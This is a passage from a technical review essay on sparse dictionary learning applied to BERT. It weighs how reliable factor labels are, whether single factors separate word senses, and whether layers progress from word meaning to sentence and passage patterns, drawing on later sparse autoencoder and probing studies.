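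The objection still applies, because the factors' labels apparently come from Wikipedia text alone. It also weakens the comparison with BERT's individual neurons, which Yun and colleagues dismissed as meaningless without a blind test or any figures. Bolukbasi and colleagues used blind annotators and found patterns in most of the neurons they examined. A simple way to test the labels would be to keep the dictionary fixed and read each factor's top examples from novels or questions.

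### How reliable such labels are in newer work

Since 2023, most work of this kind has used sparse autoencoders, whose dictionary vectors researchers call features. A language model usually writes the labels from the top examples, and another language model scores them by predicting where the feature will be active. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores are repeatable, using four collections of text and repeated random draws of examples. Their reliability measure is 1 when all the variation comes from lasting differences between features, and they count anything under 0.5 as poor. Changing the collection or only redrawing the examples gave values between about 0 and 0.41. On one of the four scores, the ten best features for two general web collections overlapped less than chance would predict. The average score over all features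 was fairly steady, so these methods can be good enough to describe a whole dictionary but unreliable for a single factor.

Top examples also show where a feature is active, but not where it fails to activate on similar text. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model a feature's activating examples, without any label, and had it write similar texts. Of 1,347 features that had scored as highly interpretable, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor generation does not explain these failures. In a blind comparison, people judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples.

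Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found a similar weakness when they paraphrased sentences. In their widest dictionary for GPT-2, common features stayed active in about 96% of cases and rare ones in about 59%. Their autoencoders keep a fixed number of features per word, so a feature can be dropped when another becomes slightly more active. Yun and colleagues do not fix the number of active factors, but their penalty also sets weak coefficients to zero, so a small change of wording could switch off a weakly active factor.

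In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three experts checked machine-written labels for 16,384 features. They judged 45% to 51% of the features well explained, and most of the rest too incoherent to have a good label. These shares are rough, because each expert fully classified only about 100 features and a program extended their judgements to the others. Their category "missed context" covers labels that omit a shared topic, domain or tone, as seems to have happened with factor 35.

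One of the three experts habitually read the proposed descriptions before the examples, and later changed three verdicts from inadequate to well explained. The other two read the examples first and made no such changes. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, the tendency to hold on to one's first interpretation. Yun and colleagues' appendix prints each label above its examples, so readers who agree with a label may be anchored too.

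### What the method gains over probing

A probe learns from text already labelled for the property of interest (Belinkov, *Probing Classifiers*, 2021). Nobody would have labelled a corpus for measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, or for the two-year names of football seasons, so no probe would have found the factors for them. Finding such factors is the main gain from sparse coding, and later work on sparse autoencoders supports this. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering unknown concepts but disappointing for acting on known ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that methods trained on labelled data often do better when the concept is known in advance.

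However, the researcher's expectations still influence how factors are labelled. A factor gets a name only if a person can recognise a pattern in its examples, and that person is likely to notice familiar patterns first, such as "past tense".

Probing also has better-developed controls than reading labels from top examples. One is to give the words random labels and retrain the probe. If it does nearly as well, it has memorised the words, and its accuracy shows little about the model. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), from which Yun and colleagues take their criticisms of probing, points out that different probes can still lead to contradictory conclusions. Reading labels from top examples has no standard control, although random directions, which Bolukbasi and colleagues used in their experiment, would be an obvious one. Neither method shows that BERT uses the information when it predicts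 a word.

The two methods work best in sequence. A dictionary can suggest a pattern that nobody thought to look for, and labelled text can then show how well the factor tracks it, including on words outside the top examples. Yun and colleagues did this for one factor, which responds to *left* as a verb.

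## Factors that separate the uses of one word

The factor for *left* as a verb is number 30. Yun and colleagues use it to support the broader claim that factors strongest in BERT's early layers usually correspond to one specific meaning of a word. The claim holds fairly well for *left* but less well for some of the other words they list.

### From every *left* to the verb

At layer 0, the five top examples printed for factor 30 all contain *left*, but in unrelated uses. Two are verbs (a man left his family, and some banks were left broke). The other three are a left hand, a left halfback and the left wing of a political party. At layer 2 most examples are verbs, though one is about somebody called Lefty, whose name BERT presumably splits into *left* and *y*. At layer 4 they are all verbs. (One label in the figure says layer 6, but the same five examples open the appendix's list for layer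 4.)

The dictionary is the same at every layer, so any change between layers must come from BERT's vectors. If the layer 0 vectors contain no context yet, a factor that matches one use of *left* matches every use. Higher layers add context, and the coefficient of factor 30 then falls for *left* as a direction, because its vectors move away from that factor or other factors account for part of them. Yun and colleagues do not report whether the dictionary has a separate factor for this meaning.

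To measure the change, they took the sentences containing *left* from the Brown corpus, about a million words of American English with hand-checked part-of-speech tags, and compared factor 30's coefficients for the verb uses with those for all other uses. At layer 0 the two groups had the same average and overlapped completely. At layer 2 the verbs had clearly higher coefficients, and at layer 4 a single cutoff separated the groups almost perfectly.

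They then fitted a logistic regression to the layer 4 coefficients. With only one input, this amounts to choosing the cutoff above which a *left* counts as a verb. They compared it with two part-of-speech taggers, an averaged perceptron (a simple, fast classifier) and a version of BERT-base fine-tuned for tagging. Precision is the share of predicted verbs that are verbs, recall is the share of verbs found, and F1 combines the two:

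| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron tagger | 92.7 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| Fine-tuned BERT tagger | 97.5 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Cutoff on factor 30, layer 4 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 |

### What the comparison with the taggers shows

One factor does better than two classifiers trained on labelled data, which Yun and colleagues call fascinating, but its lead over BERT is tiny. For every 1,000 verbs, the cutoff makes about 70 mistakes, the BERT tagger 72 and the perceptron 120. *Left* probably occurs only a few hundred times in the Brown corpus, so the cutoff and the BERT tagger differ by less than one mistake.

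The cutoff also used labelled data, because the regression was fitted to uses of *left* marked as verbs or not. It only had to separate those two groups for one word, while the taggers choose among many tags for every word in a sentence, and nobody tuned them for *left*. The paper does not report what text the taggers were trained on, or whether the regression was tested on sentences it had not been fitted to. The second omission matters little, since a regression with two parameters can hardly memorise anything.

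A bigger problem is that Yun and colleagues chose to test factor 30 because its top examples already looked like verbs. The result shows that a dictionary learned without grammatical labels can contain a direction that tracks a grammatical distinction very closely, but it doesn't show how many other factors would pass a similar test.

It also does not show that sparse coding was needed to find such a direction. The missing control is to fit the same kind of cutoff to each of BERT's 768 original numbers and report the best one. A later study, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026), gives some reason to think that single units might do well. It examined the 3,072 units in the feed-forward network of each BERT-base layer, using 407 words with two distinct meanings each. For an average word, about 18 to 27 units per layer (0.6% to 0.9%) had average activations for the two meanings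 that differed by more than two standard deviations. With only 5 to 15 sentences per meaning, some of these units would pass by chance, but probably not all.

The test also measures part of speech, not sense. For *left* the two largely coincide, since the verb and the direction are historically unrelated words. But the test cannot show whether factor 30 separates departing from bequeathing, because both are verbs. SemCor, the collection labeled with WordNet senses that Berend used, is built on the Brown corpus, so Yun and colleagues could have checked this on some of the same text.

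### Does each factor have one sense?

Yun and colleagues say that the top words for their early-layer factors "are disambiguated into a single sense", and that the 1,000 strongest examples of factor 30 all mean leaving or exiting. Their appendix prints fifteen examples per factor at layer 4, so readers can check for themselves.

All fifteen examples for factor 30 use "left" as a verb, and in twelve of them someone or something departs or quits. In the other three, a man "left everything to his son", a story was left unfinished, and a government left thousands unemployed. WordNet lists bequeathing and leaving something in a certain state as separate senses from going away. Factor 30 therefore has one sense if the verb is only being distinguished from the direction "left", but several by the standard of the word-sense tests.

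The other word factors vary more. Here are the counts for the four factors that Yun and colleagues label with a single word:

| Factor and label | Contain the word | Have the label's part of speech | Have the label's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, *left*: leaving, exiting | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| 2, *mind*: what makes a person aware | 14 | 15 | about 14 |
| 16, *park*: a first or last name | 15 | 15 | 6 |
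| 33, *light*: what makes things visible | 15 | 12 or 13 | 6 or 7 |

Factor 33 is the clearest counterexample. Its examples include fading light, laser light and a light-filled video, but also a light-brown Volkswagen, a light industrial building, a red-light district, a toy company called Early Light, and three people or groups shown in a sympathetic or unflattering light. The industrial building is enough to make factor 33 fail even the loose standard that factor 30 meets, because *light* as the opposite of *heavy* is a different word in origin. The "sympathetic light" could be defended as a metaphor from illumination, and the pale brown as a related meaning. The Volkswagen is one of the three examples the main text gives as evidence of a single sense.

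Factor 16 is similar. Six of its examples are about people called Park and three are about the band Linkin Park. The rest include South Park, a football ground, Central Park Zoo and theme park guests. The examples share the word *park*, and the factor may be more active on names.

Factor 2 is better. Four of its examples use the idiom *make up one's mind*, which fits the definition only loosely, but none of the fifteen is about minding a child or the cold. The example without the word *mind* is about "a memory in your head". *Head* means nearly the same thing here, so this factor seems to respond to meaning as well as form.

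Factor 47, labelled "plants: noun, vegetation", comes closest to representing a sense rather than a single word. Its fifteen examples include both *plant* and *tree*, and all refer to vegetation, none to a power plant or a car plant. A factor that groups different words with one meaning and excludes another meaning of the same word is much stronger evidence of a sense than one that responds to only one spelling. Yun and colleagues ran their Brown corpus test on *left*, but *plant* would have been more informative because its vegetation and factory senses are both nouns.

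### Spelling and meaning inside BERT

Factors like 16 and 33 are what one would expect if the word itself still dominated BERT's vectors at layer 4. Ait Hou and Hwa measured this with four kinds of sentence pair. The target words in a pair are either the same or different, and so are their meanings. For each kind, they calculated the average similarity $S$ between the activations inside a layer, and combined the four averages into one ratio:

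$$R = \frac{S_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - S_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{S_{\text{both the same}} - S_{\text{both different}}}$$

Suppose the similarity is 0.5 when the word and the meaning are both the same, 0.4 when only the word is the same, 0.3 when only the meaning is the same, and 0.2 when neither is. Sharing the word then adds 0.2 and sharing the meaning adds 0.1. The word accounts for two thirds of the total effect and the meaning for one third, and $R$ is the difference between these shares, 0.33. This reading requires the two effects to be additive, and Ait Hou and Hwa found that they nearly are.

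In BERT-base, $R$ falls from 0.66 in the first layer to 0.40 in the fifth and 0.21 in the last, so the word's share of the effect falls from about 83% to 70% and then 60%. Context matters more in deeper layers, but the word itself has a larger effect than its meaning in every layer. The same was true in all nine models tested, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters. The measure probably understates the effect of meaning somewhat, since two synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing in their sentences.

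Ait Hou and Hwa also examined sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that reads only from left to right. Of the features active for an ambiguous word, 18% to 33% responded about equally strongly to both meanings, depending on the layer. The proportion was about the same in a dictionary four times as large. They interpret these features as representing the word's form, but their criterion also admits other kinds of features. Their main example responds equally to both meanings of 232 different words and is active on 47.5% of all inputs. It cannot represent the form of any one of those words, and may have nothing to do with word identity. A feature for plural nouns would also count as blending two senses, though nothing would be wrong with it.

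Their practical advice applies to the factors from 2021. If a feature's top examples all share a word, a researcher should test whether the feature separates that word's meanings before labeling the feature with a meaning.

### Testing sparse autoencoders on ambiguous words

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) started from the words, whereas Yun and colleagues chose a word to fit a factor. It used 1,112 pairs of sentences from Word-in-Context, an existing test in which both sentences in a pair contain the same target word. Half of the pairs use the word with the same meaning, and half with different meanings. For example, *space* has different meanings in a sentence about astronauts walking in outer space and one about the space between someone's teeth, but the test counts its meaning as the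 same in the teeth sentence and one about an open space in the jungle. All the target words are single tokens in GPT-2 small.

For each sentence, the researchers computed the language model's vector for the target word, encoded it with a sparse autoencoder, and noted the feature with the largest coefficient. Ideally, this strongest feature would be the same for both sentences when the meaning is the same and different when it is not. They scored three publicly available autoencoders, each trained on a different language model. The last column is what one would get if the strongest feature never changed:

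| | GPT-2 small | Pythia 70M | Gemma 2 2B | Never changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, same feature (recall) | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Different meaning, different feature (specificity) | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

In GPT-2 small, the strongest feature changes in 38% of the pairs with different meanings and only 6% of those with the same meaning, so a change is evidence of a different meaning. But the strongest feature stays the same in the other 62% of pairs with different meanings, or about 345 of 556. In the other two models, the strongest feature changes almost as often when the meaning stays the same as when it differs.

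The last column also shows that F1 is a poor summary here. An autoencoder with the same strongest feature for every sentence would score 0.67, higher than the autoencoders for Pythia and Gemma. Minegishi and colleagues use F1 to rank types of autoencoder and conclude that the standard type does better than TopK and JumpReLU, two newer types designed to reconstruct vectors more accurately with fewer active features. But most of the newer ones score 0.62 to 0.67 at layer 4, no better than if their strongest feature never changed. One of them has a recall of 0.995 and a precision of 0.50, so its strongest feature hardly ever changed.

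Larger dictionaries helped up to a point. In the group's own autoencoders for layer 4 of GPT-2 small, accuracy rose from 0.60 with 6,144 features to 0.67 with 49,152, and was 0.66 with twice that many. By default, the group trained these autoencoders on Word-in-Context sentences, which should have made the test easier.

### What this implies for the 2021 claim

If most words had features as well separated as factor 30 seems to be, the strongest feature should change more often than this. Factors 16 and 33, which stay with a word through several of its meanings, look more typical than factor 30. But the comparison between the two tests is loose. GPT-2 small sees only the text before a word, while BERT sees both sides. *Left* is also an easy word, because grammar alone separates its main uses. Grammar does not separate the uses in the examples that Minegishi and colleagues print, such as two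 nouns for *space* and two verbs for *save*.

The test also uses only the identity of the largest coefficient in the code. Suppose a feature for *left* has a coefficient of 8 on the verb and 3 on the direction, and is the strongest feature in both cases. Yun and colleagues' cutoff would separate the two uses, but this test would not. The test would also miss the difference between two uses that share a strong feature for the word but have different weaker features for the topic. Berend's method added up evidence from the whole code, which may be part of why it could choose among fine-grained WordNet senses.

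Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature may have nothing to do with the word's meaning, and suggest comparing the whole distribution of features. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the quarter of features that account for the largest share of activation with the rest, across more than 600 autoencoders. They gave a language model a description of a feature and asked it to rank three texts by how strongly each activated the feature. It ranked all three correctly 61.8% of the time for the dominant features and 64.1% for the others. The gap is small and absent in two of the seven types of autoencoder, but it suggests that the largest coefficient is not the best place to look for a single clear meaning.

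### Whether deeper layers separate meanings better

Yun and colleagues concluded from factor 30 that BERT finishes disambiguating words in its early layers. Minegishi and colleagues found that specificity in GPT-2 small improves from about layer 6 of 12, and concluded that deeper layers separate meanings better.

Specificity alone can't establish that, as they warn, because a code with randomly chosen features would score nearly 1. Its strongest feature would almost always change between two sentences, whether or not the meaning did. Reconstruction error also rises with depth, so a less stable code could explain part of the trend. When they repeated some experiments at layer 6, the standard autoencoder's recall was 0.81, compared with 0.90 at layer 4. Accuracy was slightly lower at layer 6 for four of the five dictionary sizes and slightly higher for the largest. From layer 4 to layer 6,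 the strongest feature seems to change more often without becoming a better guide to meaning.

In studies that compare whole vectors, without a dictionary, the layer that best separates a word's meanings depends on the model. *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used 100 English words with two unrelated meanings and ten sentences for each meaning. It measured how much smaller the angle is between two uses with the same meaning than between two with different meanings, after correcting for the angles between random words. The difference was largest at layer 7 (18.5 degrees) for the version of BERT-base that Yun and colleagues used, and at layer 9 (9.6 degrees) for GPT-2 small. Across 21 models, no relative depth was consistently best.

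A model can still distinguish two meanings of a word when their vectors move closer together in the last layers. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, tracked ambiguous words through GPT-2 small and two larger models. In GPT-2 small, the average cosine distance between two uses with unrelated meanings was 0.07 in the early layers, 0.22 in the middle and 0.17 in the late ones, but the model's predictions for the next word kept diverging up to the end. When the researchers replaced a word's late-layer vector in one sentence with its vector from the other, about 96% of the ten most likely next words matched those for the sentence the vector came from.

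In BERT, factor 30 can separate verbs from non-verbs in early layers even though whole-vector distance peaks later, because a cutoff on one coefficient only requires the two groups to differ along one direction. Berend's experiments with BERT-large also found that part of speech is easiest to extract at lower layers than word senses are. Yun and colleagues' finding that disambiguation happens in early layers may therefore apply to grammatical distinctions, such as between the verb and non-verb uses of *left*, while distinctions between two nouns or two verbs take more layers.

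## From words to sentences to long passages: the order across layers

Yun and colleagues divide transformer factors into three levels. The lowest is word meaning, such as the different uses of *left*, which they say BERT works out in its early layers. The other two, patterns within a sentence and patterns across a long passage, they say develop later. Other researchers now cite this order as a finding about layers. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), for example, credits Yun and colleagues with showing that shallow layers capture low-level features and deeper layers capture high-level patterns.

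The evidence that layers progress from words to larger patterns is fairly good, with exceptions. Yun and colleagues have almost no evidence about layers for the step from sentences to long passages.

### The importance score

Because all the layers share one dictionary, a researcher can compare a factor's strength from layer to layer. Yun and colleagues do this with an importance score. For factor $c$ at layer $l$, it is the average of the factor's 1,000 largest coefficients at that layer:

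$$I_c^{(l)} = \frac{1}{1000} \sum_{x \in X_c^{(l)}} \alpha_c(x)$$

Here $X_c^{(l)}$ is the set of 1,000 word vectors from layer $l$ on which factor $c$ is strongest, and $\alpha_c(x)$ is the factor's coefficient in the code for $x$. Plotting the score against the layer gives a curve for each factor.

Yun and colleagues describe two shapes of curve. The curves of word-level factors, such as number 30 for *left*, peak in the early layers and then slowly decline. The other curves rise slowly and peak in the upper layers, and most factors that peak after layer 6 respond to something larger than a word. The appendix shows 16 curves of each shape, and the two sets look clearly different. It doesn't include a count of the remaining factors whose curves fit neither shape.

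The curves are also smooth. Yun and colleagues infer that a strong feature from the early layers continues to the top with less and less weight as other features join it. They found no particular pattern in the same curves for single numbers in BERT's vectors, but this comparison may exaggerate the dictionary's advantage. Random directions would have been a fairer control, because layer normalisation rescales each of the 768 numbers differently, so a single number can jump from one layer to the next, while a direction that combines hundreds of them averages out many of the jumps.

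### Patterns within a sentence

For ten of the sentence-level factors, Yun and colleagues took the 200 strongest examples at each of four layers and counted how many fit the factor's label. These are the percentages, sorted by the figure for layer 4:

| Factor | Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Unit conversion in brackets | 0 | 0 | 64.5 | 95.5 |
| 184 | Institution with its abbreviation | 0 | 15.5 | 39 | 63 |
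| 86 | Two-year name of a football season | 0 | 100 | 85 | 95.5 |
| 195 | List of nouns | 8 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 125 | Profession and name of a person being paraphrased | 15.5 | 99 | 100 | 98.5 |
| 225 | US place given as city and state | 51.5 | 91.5 | 91 | 77.5 |
| 50 | Doing or making something again | 74.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 42 | Something unfortunate happened | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 193 | Span of years | 97 | 95.5 | 96.5 | 95.5 |
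| 102 | African names | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Factor 13 is the best case for gradual construction. At layers 4 and 6 its strongest examples have brackets but no unit conversions. The brackets contain, for instance, the number of goals a footballer scored, the issue number of a history journal, or the name of the actor who played a film role. At layer 8 most examples are measurements such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". By layer 10, fourteen of the fifteen printed examples are conversions, counting sums of money given in two currencies. The other gives the maiden name of Roger Federer's mother in brackets. Brackets and numbers appear before the full pattern, as one would expect if BERT builds it from simpler parts.

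The factor for abbreviations develops in the same way but more slowly, and its percentage is still rising at layer 10. The factors for football seasons, lists and paraphrased speakers change almost completely between layers 4 and 6.

The last three rows don't fit this order. Between 94% and 99% of their examples already match the label at layer 4, where factor 30 finishes separating the verb *left* from its other uses. These supposedly later patterns are therefore present by the time this word-level distinction is complete. The table starts at layer 4, so it doesn't show when they first appear. Two of the three may need little context, since African names contain distinctive word pieces and words such as *died* and *fever* suggest misfortune in almost any sentence.

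The percentages have two further weaknesses. First, the labels seem to summarise the layer 8 examples printed beside them in the table, which partly guarantees a good fit at that layer. A low figure at layer 4 can then mean either that the pattern has not developed or that the factor stands for something else there. Second, the 200 examples may come from far fewer passages, as with factor 50's printed examples. Six of the fifteen examples printed for African names mention the same man, Mwanga.

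### Repeated text and the openings of biographies

Factor 297, one of two factors for long-range patterns that Yun and colleagues describe in detail, responds to repetition. One of its top passages contains the song title "Can't Get You Out of My Head" twice. Another, which lists who may use an airline's lounges, contains a phrase about Star Alliance passengers three times. They suggest that the factor detects two or more nearly identical vectors at layer 10, whatever the vectors represent.

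Factor 322 responds to the start of a biography. For this factor, LIME gives high weights to the person's name, age, career and family relations. Yun and colleagues treat each of these as sentence-level information and conclude that BERT combines them into a higher-level pattern.

The repetition factor is more plausibly long-range, since a repetition requires an earlier or later occurrence. But the passages are short, and in about a quarter of the twenty in the appendix, the only obvious repetition is a name or a code, such as the scientist Krivenko or the abbreviation GBRMPA. A factor for unusual names that BERT splits into pieces and that occur more than once would have many of the same top examples.

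One sentence is often enough to activate the biography factor. "Stanley Kubrick was born on July 26, 1928" has the name and the date, and the first sentence of the article on Babe Ruth has his name, dates and career. Two of the passages describe marriages, giving the bride's dates and parents, and are not article openings. The factor may respond to the formula Wikipedia uses to introduce a person, wherever it occurs.

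The appendix lists two more high-level factors. The strongest examples of the war factor are about battalions, warships and medals, and those of the music production factor are about pop singers' videos, tours and recordings. Almost any sentence from such an article identifies its topic, so a topic is not a dependency between distant words. Even Zhang and colleagues' dictionary for static vectors had a factor for medicine. The highest level therefore mixes repetition, a fixed formula and topics.

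### From the curves to the claim

The argument for an order across layers needs four premises:

1. A factor's importance score peaks at the layers where BERT develops the information that the factor represents.
2. A smooth curve means that the factor stays active on the same words from layer to layer.
3. Factors that peak early represent word meanings, and factors that peak late represent larger patterns.
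4. Among the late factors, those for long passages develop after those for sentences.

Yun and colleagues concede that the importance curves of sentence-level and long-range factors are too similar to tell apart, so the scores do not support placing long passages after sentences in the order. They separated these factors by hand, after reading the top examples with the help of LIME. The three levels are therefore based partly on layer and partly on their judgement of how much text a pattern spans. The researchers did not measure this span, but they could have used the LIME weights to compute how far the important tokens lie from the highlighted word, and then checked whether factors with a wider reach peak at higher layers.

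The link between early peaks and word meanings holds for the examples they chose, with the reservations about *park* and *light* from the previous section. Late peaks are less consistent. Factor 51, which they list among the sentence-level factors, responds to the possessive *'s*, which appears in fourteen of its fifteen printed examples. This is the same kind of task as picking out the verb *left*, which they put at the lowest level, since both involve recognizing one use of a word piece.

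Even for factor 30, it is doubtful that the peak marks the place of learning. Its score is among those that are highest in the early layers, but at layer 0 the factor did not distinguish the verb from the other uses at all. If the score was already high at layer 0, it was high before the factor carried the information in its label. Differences between layers in the length and average of BERT's vectors can also move a peak, as described earlier.

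The premise about smooth curves has the most serious problem, because the program picks the 1,000 strongest words afresh at each layer. Here is a made-up case with six words, where the score is the average of the two largest coefficients:

| Word | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 6 |
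| Importance score | 7 | 6.5 | 6 |

The score declines as gradually as in the published curves, but the factor is never active on the same word at two layers. Showing that a feature continues up the network requires following individual words across layers. Yun and colleagues did something close to this when they compared the average coefficient of factor 30 on the same uses of *left* at layers 0, 2 and 4, but they did not do it for the upper layers or for any other factor.

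### One sparse autoencoder for all layers

Lawson and colleagues followed individual words on a large scale. They cite Yun and colleagues as the earlier attempt, and their sparse autoencoders are the closest successors to the shared dictionary. They worked mainly with Pythia language models, which read from left to right, in sizes from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The default autoencoder has 64 features per dimension of the model's vectors and keeps at most the 32 largest coefficients for each vector. They trained it on a billion tokens of text, with the same number of vectors from each layer.

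They first made a comparison that is missing for BERT by also training autoencoders of the same size on single layers of the three smallest Pythia models. The autoencoder trained on a given layer reconstructed that layer best, as expected, but the shared one came close and was more consistent across layers. A single dictionary can therefore serve all the layers of these models without being larger than a dictionary for one. Few pairs of features in the shared dictionary pointed in nearly the same direction, so it did not seem to have learned several copies of each feature for use at different layers.

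Lawson and colleagues found that, for a single prompt, most features were active at only one layer. Over ten million tokens, the same features were active at many layers, because the active layer varied from token to token. They had also expected that once a feature switched on for a given token, it would instead stay active at the layers above.

To measure this, they turn a feature's coefficients into shares. If feature $j$ has the coefficient $h_j(x_{t,l})$ on token $t$ at layer $l$, the share of that layer is

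$$P(l \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,l})}{\sum_{l'} h_j(x_{t,l'})}.$$

They then compute the variance of the layer number, weighted by these shares. Suppose a feature is active on one word only at layer 2 and on another only at layer 10, with equal strength. The variance is 0 for each word but 16 for the two together, because each layer is 4 away from the average of 6. If the feature were equally active at all layers from 2 to 10 on both words, the variance would be 6.7 for each word and for the two together.

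The results look much more like the first case. A feature's average variance for a single token was about 1% to 10% of its variance over all tokens. The abstract describes the variance over all tokens as about 100 times greater, which matches the 1% figure; at 10%, it is ten times greater.

Model size had a moderate effect. Lawson and colleagues divided the average feature's pooled variance by the variance over all features together, and this ratio broadly rose with model size, within a range of 54% to 88%. They attribute the rise to neighbouring layers having more similar vectors in larger models. In the appendix, the entropy of the shares, which is highest when a feature is equally active at every layer, also rises slightly with size. But the proportion of layers at which a feature is active on more than 10,000 of the ten million tokens does not rise, and it depends heavily on that threshold.

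Features may fail to persist across layers because each layer uses slightly different coordinates. To test this, Lawson and colleagues applied the tuned lens, the linear maps described earlier, and expected features to be active at more layers. The pooled ratio fell to between 37% and 41%, while the variance for a single token became a larger part of the pooled variance. Features persisted somewhat more on individual tokens, but the overall result stayed the same.

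These results show that a feature can have a broad, regular profile over many tokens and a narrow one on each, a possibility that the importance score cannot rule out. They do not show that BERT's factors fail to persist. Pythia, unlike BERT, uses no text after a word when representing it. Its autoencoder, unlike Yun and colleagues' method, also keeps a fixed number of features, so some may vanish at the next layer only because others have become stronger.

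### Separating what a layer adds from what it receives

Other work on sparse autoencoders supports part of the persistence claim. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) matched features between layers by the direction of their dictionary vectors. The threshold for a match was a cosine similarity of only 0.3, about three times the average for random pairs. In GPT-2 small, 86.8% of the features at layer 0 had no match at layer 1. Only 16% had no match from layer 1 to layer 2, and 60% to 70% of features persisted at later steps. In Gemma 2 2B, 82.8% of features had no match at the first step, 51.9% at the second and under 5% in later layers.

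Features that respond to a single token were mostly at layer 0 in GPT-2 small, and they were 2.7 times as likely to persist across layers as features with mixed meanings. This agrees with Yun and colleagues, who describe word-level factors that appear early and fade slowly. But a feature whose direction matches at two layers may not be active on the same word at both, so persistence of direction and persistence of activation need separate tests.

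Yun and colleagues introduce the importance score by asking where a network learns certain information. Removing what a layer has merely received would answer this more directly. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) fit a linear map plus a constant to predict a later layer's vectors from an earlier layer's, then trained the later layer's autoencoder only on what the map failed to predict. In Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B, these maps explained much of the variation at the later layer, and in Gemma the share fell as the layers grew further apart.

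The resulting dictionaries overlapped less. With 80 active features per vector, the average similarity between a dictionary vector and its nearest neighbour was 0.189, against 0.222 for ordinary autoencoders. They reconstructed less of the original vectors, but when the researchers replaced several layers of Pythia with reconstructions computed from the unaltered vectors, the model's predictions degraded less. Applied to BERT, this approach would show which factors a layer introduces, whereas a factor's importance score at layer 8 combines what that layer added with what it received from earlier layers.

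### What probing found in BERT

Independent evidence on the order of BERT's layers comes mostly from probing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained small classifiers on BERT's vectors for eight tasks, from parts of speech to working out which expressions refer to the same thing, called coreference. They left BERT's weights unchanged. For each task they trained a series of classifiers, starting with one that could use only the input vectors and then allowing one more layer each time. If $\Delta_l$ is the gain in the score from adding layer $l$, the expected layer for a task is

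$$E = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\Delta_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} \Delta_l}.$$

Suppose the score is 70 with the input vectors, 85 after adding layer 1 and 90 after adding layer 2, and then stays level until layer 6 raises it to 95. The gains are 15, 5 and 5, and the expected layer is $(15 + 10 + 30)/25 = 2.2$.

In BERT-large, the order was parts of speech, then phrases, grammatical dependencies between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference. BERT-base had the same general order. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in a Dutch version of BERT and in the multilingual version, though the information for each task was spread over several layers. The layers that worked best for Berend were in the middle for parts of speech and near the top for word senses, which also fits this order.

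The order holds only on average. In the sentence "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers for the lower layers of BERT-base labelled *toronto* as a city. They changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, only after identifying *toronto* as the thing being "smoked". Tenney and colleagues conclude that BERT can use high-level information to revise lower-level decisions.

*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) reanalysed this study and an earlier one by Jawahar and colleagues. Jawahar and colleagues had tested BERT-base on two surface tasks (sentence length and which words are present) and on eight others, three of which they classed as syntactic and five as semantic. Niu and colleagues compared each task's best layer with the supposed order of surface, then syntax, then meaning, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement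 and 0 for none. The correlation was 0.596 with all ten tasks and 0.269 without the two surface tasks.

They then built their own probe, GridLoc, which learns how much attention to pay to each word and each layer in every sentence. They trained it from 20 random starting points and recorded 30 stages of training. The correlation was 0.503 with all the tasks and 0.134 without the surface ones. The layer that received the most attention also varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of more than one layer for six of the ten tasks.

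Their objection to Tenney and colleagues is mostly statistical. For every task, the largest gain comes within the first four layers, and for six of the eight it comes at the first. The three most semantic tasks improve gradually over nearly the whole network, so their expected layer averages gains spread across many layers and doesn't identify one layer as the source of the improvement. The expected layer correlated very strongly with the supposed order (0.933), but the other measure, an average of layer positions weighted by the weights a classifier learns to give each layer, correlated only weakly (0.319, not statistically significant).

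Niu and colleagues found that layers separate surface information from the rest but do not clearly separate syntax from meaning. The importance scores are similarly limited, separating only an early group of factors from a late one. The names of the levels are also debatable in both cases. One reviewer told Niu and colleagues that tasks such as identifying whether the subject is singular or plural belonged to syntax, not meaning, and they agreed.

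### Does distance matter?

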